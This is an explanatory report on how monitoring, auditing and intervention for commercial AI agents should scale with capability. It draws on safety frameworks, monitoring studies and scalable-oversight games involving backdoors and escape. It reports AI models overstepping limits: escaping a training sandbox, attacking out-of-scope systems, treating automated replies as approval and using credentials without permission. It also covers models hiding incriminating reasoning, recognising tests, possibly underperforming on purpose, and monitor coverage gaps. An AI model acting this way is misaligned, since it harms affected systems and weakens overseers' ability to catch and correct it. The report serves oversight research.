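# How oversight of commercial AI systems should grow with their capability

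## What oversight of a commercial AI system consists of

Oversight of an AI system consists of monitoring, auditing and intervention, which let people learn what the system is doing and correct it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models that other businesses build into their own products and operations, and these models increasingly carry out work as well as answer questions. A person reads a chatbot's reply before anything else happens, but an *agent* pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service, and many of those steps take effect before anyone has looked at them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or execute financial transactions directly, grew from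 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

An agent works in a loop. Its language model writes reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, and then a *tool call*, which is a structured request, such as an instruction to open a file or run a test, that ordinary software carries out. The software returns the output, and the model writes again, until the task ends or something stops it. A *log* is the stored record of this activity. A complete log would hold every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange with another agent. Srikumar and Nguyen judge that, for a bank using agents to sign up new clients, keeping and processing all of this would be impractically expensive, so somebody has to choose what to record.

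### Monitoring, auditing and intervention

*Monitoring* means watching a system's activity while it is in use. People or software can do it, and the software is now often a second language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitors that review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. Chains of thought are useful for monitoring because today's models write them in human language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, recommends reading them for signs of an intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. *Monitorability* is how reliably an overseer can detect a system's undesired behaviour from its actions, reasoning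 text and other evidence.

*Intervention* means blocking, pausing, restricting or undoing what a system does. Monitoring depends on intervention to prevent harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring does this by triggering automated safeguards or human review. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet from an environment that should have kept it offline. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. The alert would have changed nothing if nobody had read it. Intervention also depends on monitoring, because a problem has to be noticed before it can be stopped. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent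 inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

*Auditing* is a structured examination of a system or a company against stated claims or standards. An auditor who examines what an agent did months earlier depends on the logs the company kept. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) adds that logs help only if the auditing procedure lets auditors work out from them what went wrong. A second reviewer may catch an error that the first one overlooked, but further review does not help if neither understands the system well enough to recognise that type of error.

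Audits also check the monitoring itself, including its *coverage*, which is the share of a system's activity that is monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, carried out from inside Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover traffic outside Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and entirely missed calls to subagents (helpers that a main agent starts). According to the same paper, OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. High coverage of one category of traffic therefore does not rule out a gap in another.

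Auditors need permission to publish what they find, as well as access to records. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure when nothing better exists. Suppose a monitor sees 90% of an agent's activity and flags 80% of the harmful actions within it, and the staff stop or repair half of what it flags. The company then deals with 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of the harmful actions. A perfect detector would raise that only to 45%, and if the staff had no means of intervening, the result would be zero however good the detector was. The calculation assumes that harm is as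 common in the monitored part of the activity as in the rest. That assumption fails badly in the Hugging Face case, and a company discovers such a failure only through an audit or an accident.

### Control and oversight

Much of the literature uses "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, and Manheim and Homewood try to separate them. They start from research on company boards, where control is the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight means watching over what others do without doing it oneself. For AI, they use *control* to mean operational measures that apply before or during an action, such as a programmed spending limit, a sandbox (a sealed environment for running code), a person who must approve a step, or a shutdown procedure. They use *oversight* for measures that either come after the action or belong to policy and governance, such as reviewing logs, reporting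 accidents, hearing appeals against automated decisions, and imposing liability. They call the two together *supervision*.

They argue from this that oversight can prevent harm only through a control. Anomaly detection is a form of oversight, but when it raises an alarm, someone has to use a control to stop the system. Testers who attack a model before release may find a weakness, but finding it protects no one until the developer fixes it or sets up monitoring for it.

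Whether a check counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector provides oversight of finished goods if theAI line is considered a separate system, but is a control if the line and inspector are considered one system. Agents raise the same difficulty. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI checks the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. Such a check comes too late to stop actions in the turn just finished, but in time to stop those in the next.

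The distinction is useful because it raises the question of when supervision can happen. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection as it happens, so engineers build the limits in beforehand. A bank that discovers a fraud late can sometimes reverse the transaction, so checking afterwards is good enough. Code is harder to supervise. Manheim and Homewood argue that watching an AI system change complex software in real time is not meaningful oversight, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do. Tests can reveal some of a change's effects.

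This report uses *oversight* in a broad sense that includes intervention and is close to Manheim and Homewood's "supervision". AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses the word similarly, to cover audits before deployment, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents. *Control* keeps Manheim and Homewood's narrower sense. One drawback of using *oversight* broadly is that a company can truthfully claim to oversee an agent when all it does is read the logs a week later, so it is worth asking whether a given measure acts before, during or after the event.

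### One coding agent and the people responsible for it

Suppose a *developer*, the company that trains a model and offers it to others, sells a payroll firm access to a coding agent. The firm is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the model in its own operations. Its engineers connect the agent to the firm's code and give it credentials, including a database password. An employee asks the agent to find out why some payslips show the wrong tax code, then goes into a meeting. The agent reads files and runs tests. The tests fail because the test data are out of date, so the agent uses the password to correct the records directly in the database, which turns out to be the live one.

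The division below is typical, though products and contracts differ.

| | Can see | Can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The instructions, chain of thought, tool calls and returned outputs, if the model runs on its servers | The model's next response; the session; the customer's account; the model's availability to everyone |
| Deployer | Which files and records changed, and under whose credentials; as much of the agent's text as the product passes on | The agent's access, by revoking credentials or blocking the network; can also restore data from a backup |
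| Employee | The task, the progress on the screen, the finished change | The session; the change, if the agent proposes it before making it |

The developer can read the command that altered the records but cannot tell from it alone whether the database was live or whether the employee had any right to change it. Sometimes the developer has no record of the command either. Some customers insist on this. When METR tests openly released models, for example, it uses only hosting services that support zero retention of its data. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can run it on their own machines, and Manheim and Homewood note that the developer will then generally have no oversight of it.

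The payroll firm can see the altered records and put them back, which the developer cannot do. It may lack the reasoning text that would explain why the agent altered them. The employee knows best what the task was meant to achieve, and is in a meeting. (Even an employee who sits at the screen and approves each step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, for reasons that belong with human approval.)

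Employees can do more to oversee AI systems than watch a screen. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise coding agents, found that programmers hand some checks to other agents, share some and keep some for themselves. One had built a relay that passes messages between two companies' agents, Claude and Codex, and by default freezes and alerts the programmer "if anything weird happens". This is monitoring and intervention on a very small scale, and it doesn't involve the AI developers or the employer.

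In the payroll firm's accident, then, one company holds the fullest record of the agent's reasoning and another has the power to repair the damage. Srikumar and Nguyen find that this is a general obstacle, because the data needed for monitoring is spread across parties who do not share it. They propose a common format for agent records that would show which model ran, which tools it invoked and what data it accessed. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by NIST, the US standards agency, which similarly finds that model providers, deployers and the outside firms that build applications on the models each hold different information. This makes it harder to decide who should monitor and can obscure who is accountable. The law assigns some of these duties, but unevenly.

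### Release to customers and internal deployment

The payroll firm's agent is an example of a system released to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define *internal deployment* as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. An AI company whose own engineers use its coding agent is developer, deployer and employer at once. It can compare the agent's chain of thought with the record of what changed on its servers, and it can shut off the model and revoke its credentials at the same time.

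That is why much of the best evidence on oversight comes from inside AI companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes in general terms how such a company monitors its coding agents, using a kind of system that a payroll firm would struggle to build. The automated monitor has the full context of each conversation: messages, chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. In one of the two designs the paper describes, a single highly capable model monitors almost all internal coding traffic, and the traffic it doesn't cover is mostly in custom or local set-ups. Separate classifiers (small programs that sort activity into allowed and suspect) can block actions in the most autonomous uses.

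Applying this evidence to customers' agents requires some care, because the agents differ too. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them write to experimental code or launch the training of other models. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite an agent's standing instructions. So an internal agent may have more opportunity to do damage than a customer's agent built on the same model, while its monitor has more to read. The rates of harmful actions and of detection measured inside a developer could therefore both be higher than a customer's.

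Outsiders learn much less about internal use than about released products. A released product generates user complaints, tests by researchers and press coverage whether or not its maker discloses anything. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment produces none of these, and that information gets out only when the company chooses. Internal use also comes before release. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leadership wrote to the UK prime minister in November 2026 that companies increasingly use their most powerful models in-house for months before public release, and that some of those models may never reach the market. Oversight that begins at release would miss those months. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise places some of the risks earlier than before, in the development of AI itself.

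### The task time horizon

How much work an employee can hand to an agent at once depends on how capable the agent is. The best-known measure of that capability is METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

METR hires skilled people to do the tasks and times them, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. In simplified form, with t for the human time and h for the horizon,

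P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time an agent can run by itself, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Work that would fill a programmer's day may therefore be over in an hour or two, which leaves an overseer less time to step in. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.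 All failures also count the same towards the horizon, whether the agent gave up or deleted something on the way.

Ratios between time horizons are also misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

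METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are designed to be self-contained and easy to score automatically. METR describes the human completion times as comparable to those of a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. It called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was using in mid-2026. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use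 of AI to argue that time horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

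## Why greater capability calls for stronger oversight

A more capable agent usually makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but people also give it more tasks, including ones where a mistake costs more. Whether oversight has to strengthen depends on how these changes combine. A short formula keeps track of them:

expected harm = N × p × S × (1 − d)

N is the number of actions that agents take in some period. A share p of these goes wrong, through error, misuse, or because the agent does something nobody wanted in pursuit of its task. S is the average harm such an action does if nobody intervenes, and d is the share of them that people or software catch and stop in time. Multiplying coverage, detection and remediation, as Manheim and Homewood suggest, gives a rough estimate of d.

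The argument for stronger oversight then runs as follows:

1. As agents become more capable, N and S grow.
2. The error rate p falls, but by less than N × S grows.
3. People will not accept more harm than before.
4. So d has to rise.

Suppose a company's agents take ten times as many actions as they did a year ago, each failure does five times the harm, and the error rate has halved. Harm before detection is then 10 × 5 × 0.5 = 25 times what it was. If the company used to catch 90% of harmful actions, 10% got through. To keep the remaining harm where it was, it can now let through only 10% / 25 = 0.4%, so d must rise from 90% to 99.6%. In general, when N × p × S grows by a factor k, the new share d′ has to satisfy

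1 − d′ = (1 − d) / k.

The change is larger than it looks from the percentages, because the company used to miss one harmful action in ten and must now miss no more than one in 250. If coverage, detection and remediation were all equally good, each would have to improve from about 96.5% to about 99.9%. If the monitor doesn't cover 1% of the agents' activity, the company can't meet the target, assuming harm is as common there as elsewhere.

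The required d depends heavily on p. If the error rate fell tenfold, harm before detection would rise only fivefold and a d of 98% would be enough. If it fell fiftyfold, oversight could stay as it was. The required d also depends on what one wants to hold constant. Ten times as many actions presumably bring more benefit too, and holding harm *per action* constant would require a d of only 96%. That standard is reasonable for mistakes a firm can reverse at its own expense, but harder to defend when the harm falls on people who get none of the benefit.

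The formula also averages over very different kinds of action. A thousand misnamed files and one deleted database can contribute the same expected harm, but d may differ between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model of September 2026, suggests that a monitor that sees only a model's actions would flag many highly destructive ones, whereas deliberate underperformance is hard to tell from an honest mistake. A careful estimate would apply the formula separately to each kind of action. The terms are also not independent, because greater ability can lower d directly. For example, Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

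### Longer tasks and more powerful tools

The tasks METR was using in mid-2026 could not reliably measure the longest time horizons. Newer evidence of how far an agent can get alone comes from AISI's hardest hacking exercise, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The agents were told to gain administrator control of the research department's systems and received no further help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

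GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. (These are the agents' own running times, so they are not comparable with METR's time horizons.) With the better model, an overseer therefore had about a third as much time to notice the same break-in. Its runs were also cheaper, at $168 each compared with $429, and a lower price tends to raise N.

AISI listed many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small and had no real users, and a misconfiguration gave the agents a better starting position than intended. The most important caveat for the formula is that the network had automated protection but no security staff, so the exercise shows how much damage an agent could do when d is low. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber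 Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar point, saying the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Another outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found the largest gains on long tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The differences were smaller on short, separate challenges, where both models did well.

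The damage an agent can do also depends on its tools. Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, reports in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) that "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tools. These tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into action tools, *perception* tools, which read data, and *reasoning* tools, which analyse it. Fourteen human experts checked samples and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

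The 27% and the 65% are shares of downloads, which Stein uses as a proxy for use. Only 36% of the tools published by developers are action tools. Stein had download counts for about a fifth of the servers (the small programs that package the tools) and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. He could not observe whether agents called the tools. As Stein acknowledges, the figures may therefore reflect what developers are trying out more than what companies run every day. They also exclude companies' private tools. Among tools from registered companies, the shift was steeper, from 21% to 71%.

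For N, the volume matters more than the share. Downloads rose about 175-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, from 80,000 to 14 million, while the share of action tools grew by a factor of 2.4 over the slightly longer period of the study. Part of the growth in downloads comes from the spread of a standard that first appeared in November 2024, so it overstates the growth in agents' activity, perhaps by a lot.

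The evidence on stakes is weaker. Stein rated the stakes of each tool by the occupation it supports, using a US survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as systems administration. But finance has more high-stakes tools than expected from the overall pattern. The number of MCP servers able to make payments also rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026.

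### Overseers weaker than the agents they watch

If agents improve and their overseers do not, d may fall just when it needs to rise. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this effect. They model oversight as a game between a *Guard*, typically the weaker model, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it. Both receive Elo ratings, the system chess uses to rank players. With E_G for the Guard's rating and E_H for the Houdini's,

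P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

Those ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, the paper uses scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and examines how skill at each game changes as general ability rises. It assumes that plotting skill against general ability gives a sloped line with a flat stretch at either end. Below some level of general ability a model can't play the game at all, and above a higher level it plays as well as possible. In between, skill rises steadily, and the slope can differ for Guards and Houdinis. When the Houdinis' slope is steeper, making both models smarter by the same amount favours the Houdini.

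The researchers had language models play four games against one another:

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers look for the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two arguing models is right | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 51.7% |
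| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping its company | Guards improve, Houdinis stay roughly level | 9.4% |

The percentages in the last column are for *nested* oversight. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks the next, until the chain reaches the strongest. Smaller gaps make each step safer, but every step has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time give 0.9^5, or 59%. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result in each game, but success still falls further as the overall gap widens. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than no oversight, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

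In three of the four games, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. The low percentages come from the gap in ability between Guards and Houdinis, so an overseer that improved as fast as the agents could remain as effective or even become more so. The results are less encouraging in Backdoor Code, the game closest to a coding agent's work. Stronger Houdinis there were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they didn't hide them any better. In the formula, this means greater ability raised the number of attempts that could do harm but not the difficulty of catching each one.

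The games differ from deployment in several ways. The 400-point results are calculated from lines fitted to the games, and the calculation assumes that the steps of the chain are independent. The researchers prompted the models to deceive, whereas a payroll firm's agent is seldom trying to beat anyone. The hidden functions only had to pass automated tests, and people could often spot them. Wargames scores a story about escaping, told by a third model, and inventing an escape is very different from carrying one out. In Debate and Backdoor Code the Guard can only give a verdict, whereas a real overseer can also revoke credentials or restore a backup. But the inspector's job in Backdoor Code is easier in one respect, because it knows to look for a hidden function, while a monitor in production has to find a few harmful actions among a great many harmless ones. The paper is decent evidence that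 oversight weakens if it stays the same while agents improve, but its percentages are not estimates of d for any real product.

### Better models err less

The argument fails if p falls faster than N × S grows. GPT-6 Astra is a useful test because OpenAI and outside evaluators compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several ways, with mixed results.

OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had two models, Astra and Sol, each write a new one, with another language model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor graded any misaligned behaviour for severity on a scale up to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra at severity 3 in 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol in 73 (0.135%). It flagged neither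 at severity 4.

On this test, p roughly halved, as in the worked example. But if OpenAI's staff gave Astra a little over twice as many such tasks as they had given Sol, the total number of flagged actions would return to its earlier level, even if S had not changed.

The improvement was larger in simulated office work. OpenAI gave the models browser and computer tasks that had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but could all be completed safely. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Adding the policy that customers get by default, which tells the models when to ask for the user's approval, more than halved Sol's rate to 8.0% and lowered Astra's to 3.0%.

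The Codex flags measure p only for misbehaviour the monitor could detect. The monitor judged the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour half as often as Sol's, the true rates would be almost equal. That figure is hypothetical, but it shows how a fall in detection can look like a fall in errors. Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it was being tested, in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra's advantage did not shrink when tasks where either model showed this awareness were excluded, which is reassuring, although a model might suspect a test without writing that it does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed suspicion of being tested in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on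 the setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

AISI found the opposite on a harder kind of task. It ran the models through simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against such activity, and no real system was involved. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but it sometimes took an automated reply as approval.

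Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of the rise may come from a better model succeeding where a weaker one would have failed. That would still raise expected harm. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. If it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

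OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right. OpenAI sampled its staff's everyday requests, while AISI built a situation that tempts a model after its legitimate attempts have failed. The average error rate can fall while the rate in rare and dangerous situations rises, and a formula with a single p and a single S can't show this.

Other comparisons do not show a steady fall in p either. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 broke the rules 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the other models had about as many, differences that small could be chance. An improvement in one setting also may not carry over to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine at a loss. With improved models and a second agent supervising as "CEO",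 Claude did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

OpenAI holds that reducing p should come first. Its system card describes alignment as the main way to avoid harm at scale and monitoring as an extra layer of protection. In the formula, halving p and halving 1 − d reduce harm equally. But companies learn about p partly through monitoring, so a company that cut back its monitoring because p looked low would be less likely to notice if p rose again. Pre-release tests can't fully replace monitoring if models behave differently when tested, as at least one insider suspects. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety-related tasks it dislikes.

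### Permissions and ability

An agent that can only read files cannot delete one, however capable it is. On this view, S depends on what people allow an agent to do, and better access controls would achieve more than closer monitoring. Stein largely agrees. The underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, but the agent's tools determine whether that tendency does any damage. Agents in real use were able to delete live databases and expose patient records because they had tools for irreversible actions.

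Clear limits can be very effective even when they are only written instructions. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 of AISI's simulated runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI later published a figure of 29.2%, but the 12% is the like-for-like comparison for the 0.4%. The agent could still act against the instructions, however, and in two runs it did.

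Removing the agent's access altogether is safer if the agent can't get around the restriction, which depends partly on its capability. In Zero Energy, the models began without any login for the company's systems and ended with administrator control. In one of OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it read Slack messages by using a service's credentials without permission. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although it was flagged less often overall. Help Net Security reports AISI's warning that sandboxes could become less reliable as models get better at escaping them.

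Permissions have also grown along with ability. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period Stein studied, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability to act. These tools are hard to restrict sensibly. A company can forbid a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, but a browser can download either a file the task needs or malware, and the two can be distinguished only by context. Many companies respond by limiting how many steps an agent can take on its own. In one survey that Stein cites, 68% of deployers typically allowed no more than ten before a person intervened.

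The objection therefore holds for agents with narrow tools. A more capable model with the same read-only access to files needs little extra oversight. But if an agent has a browser, a terminal and somebody's password, the harm it can do depends heavily on the model's ability.

### The pace of adoption

Even if all this is right, companies and governments may have time to adjust. Adoption outside software is still limited, which keeps N down. Software and IT tools account for 67% of the tools in Stein's collection and 90% of server downloads. Tools for high-stakes occupations usually help with less critical tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. Many of the defences also already exist. The NCSC's Haigh told organisations that his advice was not new but that following it had become more urgent.

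Developers have also shown that they can strengthen oversight quickly when they choose to. After a long-running model took misaligned actions during internal use, OpenAI built a new monitoring system and replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says came at "significant compute cost".

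The longer an institution needs to prepare for new AI capabilities, the weaker its position. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on its first try and succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI specialises in forecasting and testing this kind of ability, so organisations with less expertise are unlikely to predict it better. Legislation takes even longer to prepare than a test. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and its obligations for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

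Slow adoption also limits N much more than S. If most firms wait several years before giving agents access to their payment systems, they will have fewer agent accidents in the meantime. But they are still exposed to agents that other people run, and a single capable agent without working safeguards can be enough to break into a network.

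## Deciding how much oversight a system gets

Nobody knows a new agent's error rate and stakes well enough to calculate the oversight it needs, so companies rely on cruder rules. Developers test what a model can do and add safeguards when it reaches a capability level they set beforehand. Deployers can instead base oversight on the task, because the same model may draft emails for one team and make payments for another.

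### From a test result to a release decision

A developer's *safety framework* is a published statement of how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do about the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one. Nine of them use *capability thresholds*, which are predefined levels of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards become necessary.

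OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* in one of these fields if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and *Critical* if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from the payroll firm's altered tax records falls far below that level, and OpenAI deals with such smaller accidents outside the framework.

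The procedure has four steps:

1. **Test the model.** OpenAI runs automated tests with the model's strongest settings, on a version that almost never refuses a request. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical.
2. **Compare the result with the threshold.** The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts or an outside evaluation. The scores inform this decision but do not settle it.
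3. **Apply the safeguards.** A High model needs them before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A report lists each way severe harm could come about, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
4. **Decide on release.** The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

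OpenAI accepts several kinds of argument that a model is safe enough, so a model that crosses a threshold could pass with modest monitoring if the other arguments were strong. OpenAI can argue that the risk from malicious users is low enough because the model refuses harmful requests, monitors catch those who get past the refusals, or only trustworthy people have access. It can argue that the risk of the model acting harmfully by itself is low enough because the model reliably follows instructions, people and software would stop it in time, or it lacks the permissions to do damage.

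Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels in the 2025 version of its framework that METR quotes. To set them, DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. It has separate levels for misuse, for machine-learning research and for misalignment.

Anthropic's policy at the time set required safeguards for each capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and, as Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

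The companies also differ in how precisely they define their thresholds. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas Microsoft uses qualitative levels because they are more flexible. Outsiders can check a benchmark score, but it can mislead if the test is flawed. Qualitative levels let experts take a test's flaws into account, but they also let a company that wants to release a model convince itself that a lower rating is justified.

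### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High. In August 2026, Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the tests also showed significant advances in Astra's ability to write code as an agent.

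OpenAI tightened its oversight before it had a final answer. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models as capable as Sol used tools. From 7 August it required monitoring for all tool use by Astra. It also applied its strictest security rules to work involving Astra, and a significant number of projects stayed paused until they could meet those rules.

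On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. Human experts had found that it could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks.

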